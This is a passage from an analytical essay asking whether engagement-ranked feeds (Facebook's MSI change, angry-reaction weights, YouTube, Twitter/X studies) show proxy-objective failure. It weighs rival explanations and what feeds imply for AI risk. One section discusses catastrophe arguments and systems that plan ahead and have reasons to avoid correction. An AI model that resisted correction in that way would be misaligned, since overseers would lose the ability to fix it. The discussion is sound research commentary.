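which is roughly the utility gained per unit of resources spent on that attribute. The designer builds the proxy from the J attributes with the highest sensitivity, lets the optimizer work for a while, then looks at the result and chooses again. In the two-attribute example, v always has a sensitivity of 1, while e has a sensitivity of 10/e. When e is 5, engagement has a sensitivity of 2 and is the right thing to pursue. At 10 the two are equal and the designer should stop. At 20, engagement has a sensitivity of only 0.5, and she should replace the proxy with v.

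The guarantee requires an efficient optimizer, one that lowers an omitted attribute only when doing so raises the proxy. The optimizer must also work slowly compared with how often the designer revises the proxy. If it might waste resources without limit, the safest choice is to switch it off at once. Above all, the designer has to see what happens to the omitted attributes and judge each revision by everything she cares about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider an optimizer that leaves all omitted attributes unchanged, so that any gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain. They concede that this is hard to arrange when the list of omitted attributes is long and unknown.

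Whether revision works in practice therefore depends on the people doing it. Leaked documents from Facebook record one attempt in unusual detail.

### "Meaningful social interactions" at Facebook

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's product managers would aim to help people interact more with friends and family, instead of helping them find relevant content. He cited research that passively consuming media on Facebook, especially video, was worse for well-being than interacting with people. He expected time spent on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall, but thought the remaining time would be more valuable.

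*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* article, reconstructs what happened from internal memos. The memos show that Facebook also wanted to keep its users, because comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and staff feared that people might eventually leave. An employee in a training video connected the two motives: "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

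Facebook measured success in points. A like earned 1 point. An emoji reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation earned 5, and a significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP earned 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before multipliers, a family photograph with 100 likes and two significant comments would earn 160 points. A post with 20 likes, 10 angry-face reactions and 10 significant comments from people arguing about it would earn 370.

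The change mostly succeeded by the company's own measures. Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Tests in August 2018 indicated that the change had slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people who used Facebook each day. According to one memo, posts from close connections were more trustworthy than posts from distant acquaintances, and users found them more meaningful.

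But in repeated surveys that summer, many users told Facebook's data scientists that the quality of their feeds had declined. In the autumn Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. He cited a BuzzFeed list of things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying, which drew 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. His staff, he wrote, felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". Peretti had his own reasons to object, since BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped 13% in the first half of the year, but Facebook's data scientists took him seriously. They wrote of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news, and blamed the heavy weight given to reshared material, in which misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent".

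Political parties had noticed too. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that a Polish party's social media team estimated the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. These are the parties' own accounts, and a party that has become more negative has an obvious interest in blaming Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz also cite Constella Intelligence, a digital risk firm, which found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics rose 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalonia in autumn 2017. That is much weaker evidence, because the period began before Zuckerberg's announcement and a secession crisis would make people angry under any ranking system.

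Facebook's staff proposed several fixes. In April 2019 a data scientist suggested limiting "deep reshares", which are reshares seen by people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Others later focused on a part of the ranking formula called downstream meaningful social interactions, which promoted a post if people further down the chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. Early tests showed that reducing this part for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. It was also making changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar.

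Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, asked Zuckerberg to apply the change more widely. She wrote in an April 2020 memo that he was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." In August 2021 Facebook announced it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the designer judges a new proxy by everything she cares about, whereas Facebook, according to Stepanov, judged the proposed revision by its effect on the proxy that needed revising. Facebook's researchers saw what the metric omitted and told the person in charge, but a drop in the metric could still block a change almost by itself.

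### The weight on angry reactions

*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, *Washington Post*, 2021) reported that Facebook had counted an angry reaction as five likes. The policy began in 2017, before Zuckerberg's announcement. A staff member warned that it could lead to a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content", according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. In 2019, Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to include misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news, according to Reason (2021).

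Facebook eventually cut the weight on angry reactions to zero. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, graphic violence and disturbing content, and Nieman Lab (2021) notes that users' activity level did not change.

Some of the criticism of the *Post*'s story is fair. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that all five new emoji got the extra weight, so Facebook had not singled out anger. The Cato Institute adds that people used "love" about 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so the policy did much more for posts that people loved. But it would still have lifted posts that made people angry above posts that people merely liked. Reason worries instead that people are sometimes right to be angry, for instance about videos of police abuse. Vendrov and Nixon had warned in 2019 that a partly aligned feed might suppress justified anger at a genocide or at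 the failure to plan for Hurricane Katrina.

The lack of change in activity is a problem for the argument from strong optimization. If the feed had already been getting all the engagement it could, improving quality should have reduced engagement, and apparently it didn't. The old weight therefore looks like an ordinary mistake about what keeps people active, and a better optimizer of activity would have had no reason to keep it. Downstream MSI may have involved a real conflict between quality and the metric, since Zuckerberg opposed the wider change only if it would lower the metric.

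### What Facebook answered, and whether the episode fits the definition

Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone asked, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions?" and answered no, since some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. He is probably right, but in the quoted memos the researchers claimed much less, that the new ranking rewarded outrage and sensationalism. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to conceding this when he told the *Journal* that people find ways to exploit any optimization and that Facebook had an integrity team to limit the damage. In reply to the story about angry reactions, the company said it was still working to understand which content creates negative experiences, so it could show less of it. Facebook did not dispute the memos' findings in any of these replies. However, the public knows the memos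 mainly through passages chosen by journalists, which rarely give the size of an effect.

The episode counts as a specification failure only if Facebook had a goal distinct from its metric. Zuckerberg publicly named stronger relationships and greater well-being as goals, and these are different from a count of comments. Facebook's second motive, stopping the decline in comments, complicates this. If that was its main goal, it largely got what it wanted. But Zuckerberg also predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook and went ahead anyway, which is hard to explain if the talk of well-being was only for show.

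That optimization raised the metric is fairly secure, because Facebook's own tests found that it slowed the decline in comments.

The condition with the weakest support is that optimization made things worse as judged by the intended goal. Stray and colleagues called meaningful social interactions "an explicit proxy for well-being" and noted that Facebook had published no information on outcomes. The surveys from summer 2018 measured how people rated the quality of their feeds, not their well-being, and those ratings could have fallen for other reasons. Meanwhile, people were spending less time on Facebook and finding posts from close connections more meaningful, which is what Zuckerberg had said he wanted.

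The evidence is better on misinformation and disturbing content, which declined when Facebook reduced the weights that had favoured them. Facebook did not want to spread such material and had a team trying to limit it. The episode was a specification failure if the intended goal included a feed reasonably free of such material. If the goal was users' well-being, the right evidence would be a randomized comparison of well-being under the old and new rankings. Facebook was well placed to run one in 2018, but there is no record of one in the memos that Hagey and Horwitz describe.

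## The case that it is something else, or something milder

A reader can accept everything in the Facebook memos and still doubt that feeds are a specification failure. The companies may have got what they wanted while other people bore the harm, as with pollution. "Aligned" may have no clear meaning for a feed. Users' own tastes may explain most of what critics blame on ranking, or the damage may have been limited and repairable. These objections do not form a single rival account. Someone who compares feeds to pollution accepts that they do serious harm, whereas someone who stresses users' tastes doubts that ranking causes most of it.

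### Advertising and the pollution comparison

A platform that sells advertising earns more when people spend longer on it. The Knight First Amendment Institute explains that companies maximize session length, engagement and daily return visits because they can sell the attention these measure, and that feeds therefore serve advertisers first and users second. Boykis (2019) writes in *Big Recsys Redux*, "The real problem is YouTube's business model."

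On this reading, engagement is a good measure of what the company wants, and the harm is an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. When a steel mill pollutes a river, its owners get the cheap steel they want, and the people downstream bear the cost of the dirty water. Similarly, suppose a change to a feed earns a company $10 million a year and costs other people $15 million. A company that measured both amounts perfectly would still make the change, so a better metric would not help, but a tax of $15 million a year would make the change unprofitable.

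Much of the alleged harm falls on users, who are part of the transaction, so the comparison with pollution is not exact. Economists sometimes use the term "internality" for a harm, such as lost sleep, that people impose on their future selves without fully taking it into account. Better information or tools for cutting down on use might reduce this kind of harm, but similar measures would not clean up a polluted river.

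The best reply to the incentive reading is that some metrics failed by the companies' own standards. YouTube stopped ranking by clicks because that promoted deceptive videos. Facebook cut its weight on angry reactions to zero without losing activity, so even a company that wanted only attention had no reason to keep that weight.

Engagement also began as a stand-in for something else. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* traces recommenders to the mid-1990s, when Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, had more posts than people could sort through unaided. GroupLens, one of the first systems, collected single-keystroke ratings from readers and used them to predict how each reader would rate other posts. Netflix started with star ratings. But getting people to rate everything they read or watched was hard, so designers turned to clicks and purchases. This history supports calling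 engagement a proxy, though it does not explain why companies kept it once advertisers were paying for attention.

A company's response when its staff find a better metric should help to separate the two readings. If it chose the old metric by mistake, it should switch whenever switching costs nothing, but if the old metric measures what it wants, it should refuse when switching would lose it money. Facebook's record is mixed. It dropped the weight on angry reactions, but Zuckerberg would not accept a wider fix to downstream MSI if it materially reduced the company's main metric. That refusal protected a metric and not revenue directly, so it fits the incentive reading only if the metric tracked something Facebook wanted, such as continued use.

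To the extent that advertising explains the harm, feeds are evidence about whose interests powerful systems serve, and much weaker evidence about how hard it is to specify a goal.

### Aligned compared with what?

Vendrov and Nixon's essay asked why recommenders were not already aligned, and someone who works on Netflix's recommender commented, "I genuinely don't know what this means." People would certainly prefer the recommendations of Netflix and YouTube to random ones, so in that basic sense the systems are already aligned. Nobody can tell whether a change improves alignment unless they can measure it.

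Another commenter was less sure that users prefer the recommendations, having tried to turn off YouTube's to avoid watching more than they wanted. This commenter proposed a different minimum standard, that users should be better off with the recommender than without it. That is harder to meet than beating random picks, which proves little because random picks from a catalogue as large as YouTube's would be nearly useless. Researchers could also compare a ranked feed with a chronological one, or with the best feed anyone could build, and the ranked feed might do well in some of these comparisons and badly in others.

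The result also depends on what the user gives up to spend more time on the feed. Suppose a woman has an hour left before she must be asleep. With a chronological feed, she scrolls for 30 minutes, each worth 1 point to her, and gets 30 minutes of extra sleep, each worth 1.5 points, for a total of 75. With a ranked feed, she scrolls for the whole hour at 1.2 points a minute, for a total of 72, so she ends up worse off even though she gets more from each minute of scrolling.

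The engineer later raised a harder problem. People say they want uplifting documentaries, but they watch reality shows about crime. If Netflix recommended what people say they want and more of them cancelled, would that mean their true preference was not to have Netflix? The engineer suggested, as a partial answer, that Netflix has a financial reason to maximize subscriptions, not viewing, so it is misaligned with what people want only if their own spending is too. This defence does not apply to a free, ad-funded feed.

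Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in the same discussion that without a clear problem to solve, nobody can be confident that a given change to a recommender will do more good than harm. Ivan Vendrov replied that some changes, such as optimizing for what users endorse when they look back, would probably be good even if existing systems had no particular fault.

The engineer is right that "aligned" is too vague to use without a baseline, but a comparison does not require an agreed ideal. Doctors have no agreed definition of perfect health, yet they can test whether a drug works better than a placebo. Researchers can likewise name a goal and test which of two feeds serves it better. The objection does more to weaken estimates that rely on an imaginary baseline, like Vendrov and Nixon's million lost life years.

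### What audiences already wanted

Munger and Phillips (2022), in *Right-Wing YouTube*, thought that demand explained more than the account many journalists have given, in which YouTube draws moderate viewers into the far right. They sorted 35 right-wing channels into conservatives, an "alt-right" that openly advocated white nationalism, and an "alt-lite" in between that enjoyed breaking progressive taboos. Views of all three groups rose between 2013 and 2016. From the middle of 2017, views of the alt-lite and alt-right fell steeply, even though these channels were uploading more videos, while views of conservative channels kept growing or levelled off. The fall began about a year and a half before YouTube started its efforts to demote far-right creators in January 2019.

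Munger and Phillips think the audience for white nationalist videos existed before the videos did. Unemployment and isolation had left some people with grievances and plenty of free time, and YouTube made videos cheap to produce and easy to find. For a while, far-right channels were the closest thing on YouTube to what many conservatives believed. When mainstream conservatives started making videos, much of the audience switched to theirs. Munger and Phillips present this only as a hypothesis consistent with the trends.

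The timing fits poorly with the simplest account of radicalization, in which the ranker steadily pushes people toward extremes, because far-right viewing should then have kept rising until YouTube intervened. But YouTube may have made unannounced changes earlier, and Munger and Phillips concede that outsiders can never be sure how much viewing is due to interest and how much to promotion by the algorithm. Total views could also fall while some individuals became more extreme.

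The view counts are also limited because YouTube's public data give only each video's total views on the day of collection (in this study, in May 2020). The monthly figures are therefore presumably the total views by then of the videos uploaded in each month. If so, the 2019 demotion could have lowered the figures for late 2018, but it could hardly explain a fall that started in mid-2017.

A rival study by Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues followed individuals and found that many people who commented on alt-right videos had earlier commented on milder channels. Munger and Phillips consider this finding valuable as description but think the "radicalization pipeline" is still a narrative, not a theory. In response to an early version of their paper, Horta Ribeiro (2019) agreed that they had touched on a key issue. The commenters may have moved because YouTube recommended more extreme videos,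 or because they already wanted them.

Research on misinformation also suggests that demand matters a great deal. In *Misunderstanding the Harms of Online Misinformation* (2024), Budak, Nyhan and colleagues reviewed behavioural research and concluded that three common beliefs are mistaken: that the average person sees a lot of problematic content, that algorithms are mostly to blame, and that wider problems such as polarization are mainly due to social media. They found that exposure is low and concentrated in a narrow fringe. David Rothschild of Microsoft Research, a co-author of the review, says in Undark's *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024) that it is "very, very rare" for people who come to YouTube for baking videos to end up at Nazi websites.

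Exposure to fake news can be highly concentrated. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* cites a finding by Grinberg and colleagues that 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposure to fake news during the 2016 US presidential election. If so, the average user in that 1% saw about 400 times as much fake news as the average user outside it.

These findings don't rule out serious harm. If 1% of Instagram's users were heavily exposed to something dangerous, that would be 30 million people, and the average user's exposure could still be close to zero. Researchers also disagree about the scale of the problem. According to Scientific American, another commentary in *Nature* called online misinformation a "bigger threat to democracy" than people think.

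Demand and ranking can also work together. Munger and Phillips include recommendations in their account because accurate matching made far-right videos easier for willing viewers to find. Munger later made audience measurement the key mechanism in *The YouTube Apparatus* (2024). Creators see their views and likes and adapt what they make, so engagement figures help determine what audiences can choose from. Creators might have made different videos if YouTube had shown them how many viewers were glad to have watched.

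If demand explains most of the far-right viewing, YouTube gave these users roughly what they wanted, and the conflict was between their wishes and other people's interests. It would then be a specification failure judged against society's goal, but not against the users' own. Demand is a much weaker explanation for compulsive use, where the complaint is that people watch more than they want to.

### A limited failure that people could correct

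Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but were "normal" technologies in the essay's sense. A normal technology can still have large effects that are hard to foresee, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they mention social media and cars as powerful technologies with unpredictable effects on society. Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025) quotes Narayanan's view that power depends on both the system and the environment in which people deploy it, and that the environment "is something that we control".

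Feeds seem to fit this view, since engineers set the weights and the system does nothing to stop them from cutting one.

Grace gives a reason to think that a small mismatch in values might not be disastrous. People's values probably differ somewhat even after long reflection, so an AI system whose values fell within the human range might be no worse to have in charge than a stranger. Incentives make a wider range of values tolerable, since even people with very bad values usually behave acceptably when it is in their interest. She imagines AI systems that maximize Amazon's market share, more or less within the law. In this scenario, everyone buys enormous amounts from Amazon, and people often wonder if it is too much, but killing everybody never looks like the best strategy. Grace does not discuss feeds, but many people would describe them in much the same way today, with scrolling in place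 of shopping.

But correction was slow and partial, and it often took outside pressure. A small number of managers controlled the environment, and they had other goals to balance. A Facebook data scientist proposed limiting deep reshares more than two years before the company announced that it was expanding tests of a different ranking for political posts. The public learned what Facebook's researchers had found because someone leaked their memos. Companies can also undo their fixes. *Misinformed about misinformation* reports that platforms have been shutting down interventions that work, and that researchers have fewer opportunities to study the harms.

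Feeds also weaken one reason to expect plenty of time for correction, which is that new technology usually spreads slowly. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into invention, innovation and diffusion. Diffusion, the spread of a tool into widespread use, tends to be slow because it depends on broad social processes. But once billions of people have an app, the company can give them all a new ranker almost at once. Facebook's 2018 change reached users without their having to adopt anything.

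### What feeds can show about more capable AI

Suppose feeds did cause real but limited harm. An optimist could take this as evidence that people can live with flawed objectives, and a pessimist as an early case of something that will get worse. How much the evidence should change anyone's mind depends on how likely that harm would be if each view were true. The table uses invented figures and starts from equal confidence in three views about what happens when a system strongly optimizes an incomplete objective.

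| View | Confidence before | Chance of limited harm from feeds if the view is true | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is harmless | 33% | 20% | 13% |
| Harm stays manageable | 33% | 70% | 47% |
| Harm becomes catastrophic as systems gain power | 33% | 60% | 40% |

Limited harm is strong evidence against the view that such optimization is harmless. It barely helps to decide between the catastrophic view and the manageable one, because on either we would expect roughly that much harm from systems that can do little more than order posts. It would be more informative to know whether harm grew as platforms adopted stronger rankers. Steady growth would favour the catastrophic view, and no growth would favour the manageable one.

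Some people argue that good behaviour at moderate levels of power reveals little about behaviour at extreme ones. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* includes a passage comparing classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, with negative utilitarians, who want above all to reduce suffering. The two groups are very alike, even in how they think, but if each could pursue its values to the limit, one would seek bliss and the other nothingness, because similar values "decorrelate hard" under extreme optimization. The mismatches that Grace thinks tolerable might then be tolerable in a feed but ruinous in a much more powerful system. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, also contend that her objections either have answers in existing work or disappear if one changes the argument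 slightly. Evidence from feeds cannot settle this dispute, because feeds operate nowhere near those extremes.

In an argument that bears more directly on feeds, Grace rewrites the case for AI catastrophe with corporations in place of AI systems. Corporations pursue goals that differ from humanity's and can do far more than any individual. By the same reasoning, they will probably take control of the future, yet people generally regard the problems they cause as manageable. One could answer that corporations consist of humans, who can rein them in, or that they are not smart or coherent enough. Grace replies that the original argument then has to include those differences. The limits on the harm from feeds include their narrow range of actions and engineers' ability to change the weights. Anyone who argues from feeds to catastrophe likewise has to explain which of the limits will not apply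 to more capable AI.

Feeds are also a selected example, because writers on AI risk began using them after feeds had become notorious. Suppose companies run 50 important optimizing systems, for tasks such as delivery routing and spam filtering, and each independently has a 5% chance of a notorious failure. The chance of at least one such failure is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. If each had a 50% chance, it would be almost 100%. One notorious failure is therefore very weak evidence that such failures are common rather than rare. Counting Facebook, YouTube and X separately adds little, because they have similar designs and make money in the same way.

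However, most of those 50 systems have fairly clear goals. If only three combined strong optimization with a vague goal, the chance of at least one notorious failure among them would be 14% at the lower rate and 88% at the higher one, so a single failure would be good evidence for the higher rate. The strength of the evidence from feeds therefore depends on how many comparable systems have caused little trouble. Search engines might be a good place to start counting them.

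It is also unclear whether people's ability to intervene would carry over. In his exchange with Vendrov, Shah argued that AI alignment is about systems that act deliberately and make plans in new situations, which recommenders do not do. Vendrov disagreed, saying that a small but growing share of recommenders used reinforcement learning, which trains a system to choose actions that bring reward, and that these could carry out complex and novel sequences of actions. Shah thought most such systems were better described as repeating what had worked in the past. If Shah is right, feeds have not been a test of whether people can correct a system that plans ahead and has reasons to avoid correction, even though Facebook's engineers could easily change a weight.

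A long period of manageable trouble would not be very reassuring either. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, points out that a transformation can be slow and still differ in kind from earlier ones. Methods that worked on feeds for twenty years could fail on a different sort of system.

Feeds are better evidence about the people who run them than about the technical problem of optimization. Facebook's ranker had no way to prevent itself from being modified, and the company's researchers had spotted the trouble, but Facebook still took years to make some of the changes they proposed. A more capable system could add technical obstacles, and the commercial obstacles would probably remain. This is a reason for some pessimism about institutions, whatever one thinks about the technical problem.

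Vendrov and Nixon hoped that work on feeds would also help with the technical problem of aligning artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. They guessed that aligning recommenders would solve 1% to 10% of that problem, though they could imagine 0.1% or 90%. They also thought fixing feeds could increase the overall risk if feeds became so helpful that people learned to trust AI with important decisions, and the methods used to align them stopped working above some level of capability.

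## Do people value what engagement ranking shows them?

A platform that tried only to please its users could still serve them badly if it misread their behavior. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to the host of a party. The host sees that a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, assumes she loved them and refills the bowl, but she may have been hoping he would take it away. Refilling the bowl would have been fine if it had held salad.

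Their model leaves out advertising. The platform in it cares only about its users' welfare, so any harm comes from treating behaviour as a guide to what people want. If they are right, changing how platforms earn money would not be enough to fix feeds.

### Two selves and one feed

In the model, an impulsive self and a reflective self share one user. The impulsive self reacts to each post as it arrives. With probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness", a post appeals to the impulsive self and the user moves on to the next one without deciding anything. Otherwise the reflective self chooses whether to stay. It gets an average value v from each post until it has had enough, and after each post there is a probability q that it still wants more. Every post also costs the user W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. The averages for one visit are then

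posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each formula covers the posts that the reflective self wanted. The second covers the posts the user views after that, which are worth nothing to her and each reduce the benefit by W. If the benefit would be negative, the reflective self never opens the app.

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9, so the reflective self wants ten posts on average and gains 0.5 from each. The platform then increases the moreishness of its posts. The last column of the table assumes that posts also get somewhat better as their moreishness rises, with v = 1.5 + 0.4p.

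| Moreishness p | Posts viewed | Benefit if v stays at 1.5 | Benefit if v rises with p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 | 4.2 |
| 0.833 | 15 | 0 | 3.3 |

When v stays at 1.5, every change that lengthens the visit leaves the user worse off but looks like an improvement to the platform, which can observe only the number of posts viewed. Just past the last row, the user quits altogether and her views drop from 15 to zero. When v rises with p, longer visits are at first better for the user, and the benefit peaks at p = 0.5. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in both cases, the level of moreishness that produces the longest visits leaves the user with no benefit.

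In this model, the feed can fail to give the user any of the benefit it could have, but on average it can't leave her worse off than if it did not exist, because her reflective self can stay away.

The model does not specify which posts are chips and which are salad, and visit length cannot be used to tell them apart. One way to find out is to ask people about the posts in their own feeds.

### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

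*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2025) uses two sets of tweets collected in February 2023 for each of 806 American Twitter users. One set was the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown the user, and the other was the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The researchers mixed the two sets in random order, so users could not easily tell which tweets the ranking had picked.

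Users rated how angry, sad, anxious or happy each tweet's author seemed, and how the tweet made them feel. If they considered a tweet political, they also judged which way it leaned, whether it was hostile to the other side, and how it changed their feelings about people on the left and right. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter, with "yes" scored as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1. Users completed 1,730 surveys in total, and some people took part several times.

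The table gives the ranked feed's difference from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 | no clear difference |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Across all tweets, the ranked feed also contained more hostility toward the reader's political opponents or own side (0.24 SD). Its tweets left readers feeling worse about the other side (−0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own (0.08 SD). These feelings were reactions to single tweets and may not last.

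Some of these effects sound bigger than they are, because a standard deviation here measures how much the average chronological feed varies from user to user, and averages over ten tweets vary less than single tweets. An earlier version of the paper with the same title (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) gives the raw figures. On a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"), tweet authors' average anger was 0.35 in the chronological feed and 0.55 in the ranked one. Hostile political tweets made up 8.5% of the chronological feed and 11.6% of the ranked one. Among political tweets, 52% expressed at least slight anger in the chronological feed and 62% in the ranked one.

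The difference between the feeds in how much users wanted the tweets was even smaller. For political tweets it was 0.065 on a scale from −1 to 1, equivalent to six or seven answers in every hundred changing from "yes" to "indifferent". For all tweets, the ranked feed scored 0.023 higher, equivalent to about two answers in a hundred. Users said they wanted most of the political tweets in both feeds.

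According to users, engagement ranking did slightly better than a chronological feed overall but somewhat worse on politics. The two feeds contained about the same number of political tweets, so the ranking presumably did better on everything else. If the goal is to show users what they say they want, engagement ranking looks like a specification failure only for political tweets, compared with a chronological feed. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the service with the ranked feed, so more engagement did not mean that users were happier with the politics they saw.

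Engagement ranking may not be the only cause of that. Elon Musk's account appeared 1,387 times in the ranked feeds, about 8% of the tweets there, and only 151 times in the chronological ones. The news site Platformer had alleged that Twitter was artificially boosting his tweets, which Musk denied. About 77% of the participants leaned left, and some of what they disliked may have resulted from a decision by Twitter's owner. The ranked feed also included more tweets from accounts that users did not follow, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of ranking from the effect of a wider pool of tweets.

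Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each user by sorting the roughly twenty tweets by whether the user wanted to see such tweets and keeping the top ten. Compared with the engagement-ranked feed, it contained less anger, sadness and anxiety. It was also less partisan, though mostly because it had fewer tweets from the user's political opponents, and less hostile, though mostly because it had fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement-ranked feed. Users' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between these two feeds.

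Many tweets had the same rating. When the researchers broke these ties in favour of tweets without political hostility, users saw much less hostility and did not see more tweets from their own side. Both results come from a pool of twenty tweets, half of which had been chosen for engagement. A platform has thousands to choose from, and might find civil tweets from the other side that people would be glad to see.

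### Users' values and their replies on X

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked people about their values in general instead of about particular posts. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American users of X and surveyed them using a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and hedonism. They used a language model to label the values each post expressed, then looked at which posts X was more likely to promote from followed accounts into the For You feed.

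They compared these using rank correlations, which are 1 when two lists are in the same order and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Users' own values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. Their correlation with the values X promoted was −0.15. It was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, and in a second study it was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. X tended to promote posts expressing conformity, security and tradition, and to demote posts expressing care for others.

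The figure of −0.15 describes how ranking changes the mix of posts from followed accounts. It does not mean that most posts in the feed conflict with users' values. Posts from followed accounts fit those values fairly well before ranking, and ranking may shift the mix only a little.

Epstein and colleagues think replies explain much of the pattern. Over the following day, the posts that users liked or reposted matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41, but the posts they replied to did not (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). X gave replies a heavy weight, so a Democrat who argued with a post she objected to may have led the system to show her more posts like it, which she may then have argued with as well.

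This explanation is plausible but rests on very little data. The analysis covers 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people. Only 6.8% of users' engagement consisted of replies, which suggests a total of about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism still needs an experimental test.

Responding to the paper, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, supported part of the explanation. He wrote that the system's prediction of replies had been the largest cause of people seeing "ragebait", and that X knew angry replies were leading people to see more of it, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He also said that X had fixed this in July 2026 with a "15x boost" to the reply prediction for friends' posts, and that the fix cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. X's August code adds 15 points to the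 weight on a reply, which is probably this boost, but that only quadruples the weight. The only evidence for the reduction is Bier's statement, and Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reports that its writer saw no such improvement in their own feed.

Stanford's summary of the research, *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026), goes further than the paper. It claims that the better the algorithm gets at reading people's behaviour, the further it drifts from what they care about. That would be important evidence about strong optimization, but the study did not compare stronger rankers with weaker ones. It found that the posts X promoted matched users' values poorly, and a crude ranker that gave too much weight to replies could produce the same result as a sophisticated one.

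### An experiment that hid toxic posts

George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and three co-authors tested the effect of hiding toxic posts and comments from social media users, in an experiment that one of them describes in ProMarket. For six weeks in the summer of 2022, 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube ran a browser extension, which hid toxic text for some of them. The researchers counted text as toxic if software predicted that at least two in ten people would find it rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. The extension reduced toxicity about as much as moving from a typical user's feed to one of the least toxic 2% of feeds, and it hardly changed the mix of topics.

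People who had toxic posts hidden from them spent about 9% less time a day on Facebook and saw fewer advertisements there. Across all three platforms, an index of engagement fell by a small 0.054 SD. The effect was strongest on Facebook and weakest on YouTube. Users partly offset the drop by spending more time on other sites, such as Reddit. The posts they wrote were also less toxic.

This is the kind of conflict between engagement and civility that the argument from strong optimization requires. But it is not yet evidence that users are worse off, because people might enjoy quarreling.

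In a survey experiment with 4,120 people, participants who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click through to the comments. The researchers then asked participants how much they would want to be paid to read similar posts later, since people should ask for more if the posts are unpleasant. By this measure, some toxic posts made people worse off and others did not. Curiosity reliably drew people to toxic posts, but clicking was not a reliable sign of whether reading them was good or bad for people.

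Other experiments have had mixed results on whether hostility keeps people on a platform. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomized trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods. The researchers concluded that hiding offensive material did not change how much people took part, how much offensive material they wrote, or how often they visited. Milli and colleagues cite a study by Piccardi and colleagues in which moving politically hostile posts lower in Twitter feeds did not reduce likes and shares. But in the large experiment described in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), users who were shown fewer toxic posts viewed fewer posts overall. They also shared less toxic material, mainly because they viewed less of everything and secondarily because they had become less inclined to share it.

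Nextdoor's users may be more polite than Facebook's, or less attached to their arguments. Either way, it seems a platform that showed less hostility would lose at most a modest amount of engagement, and possibly none.

### Which preference is the real one?

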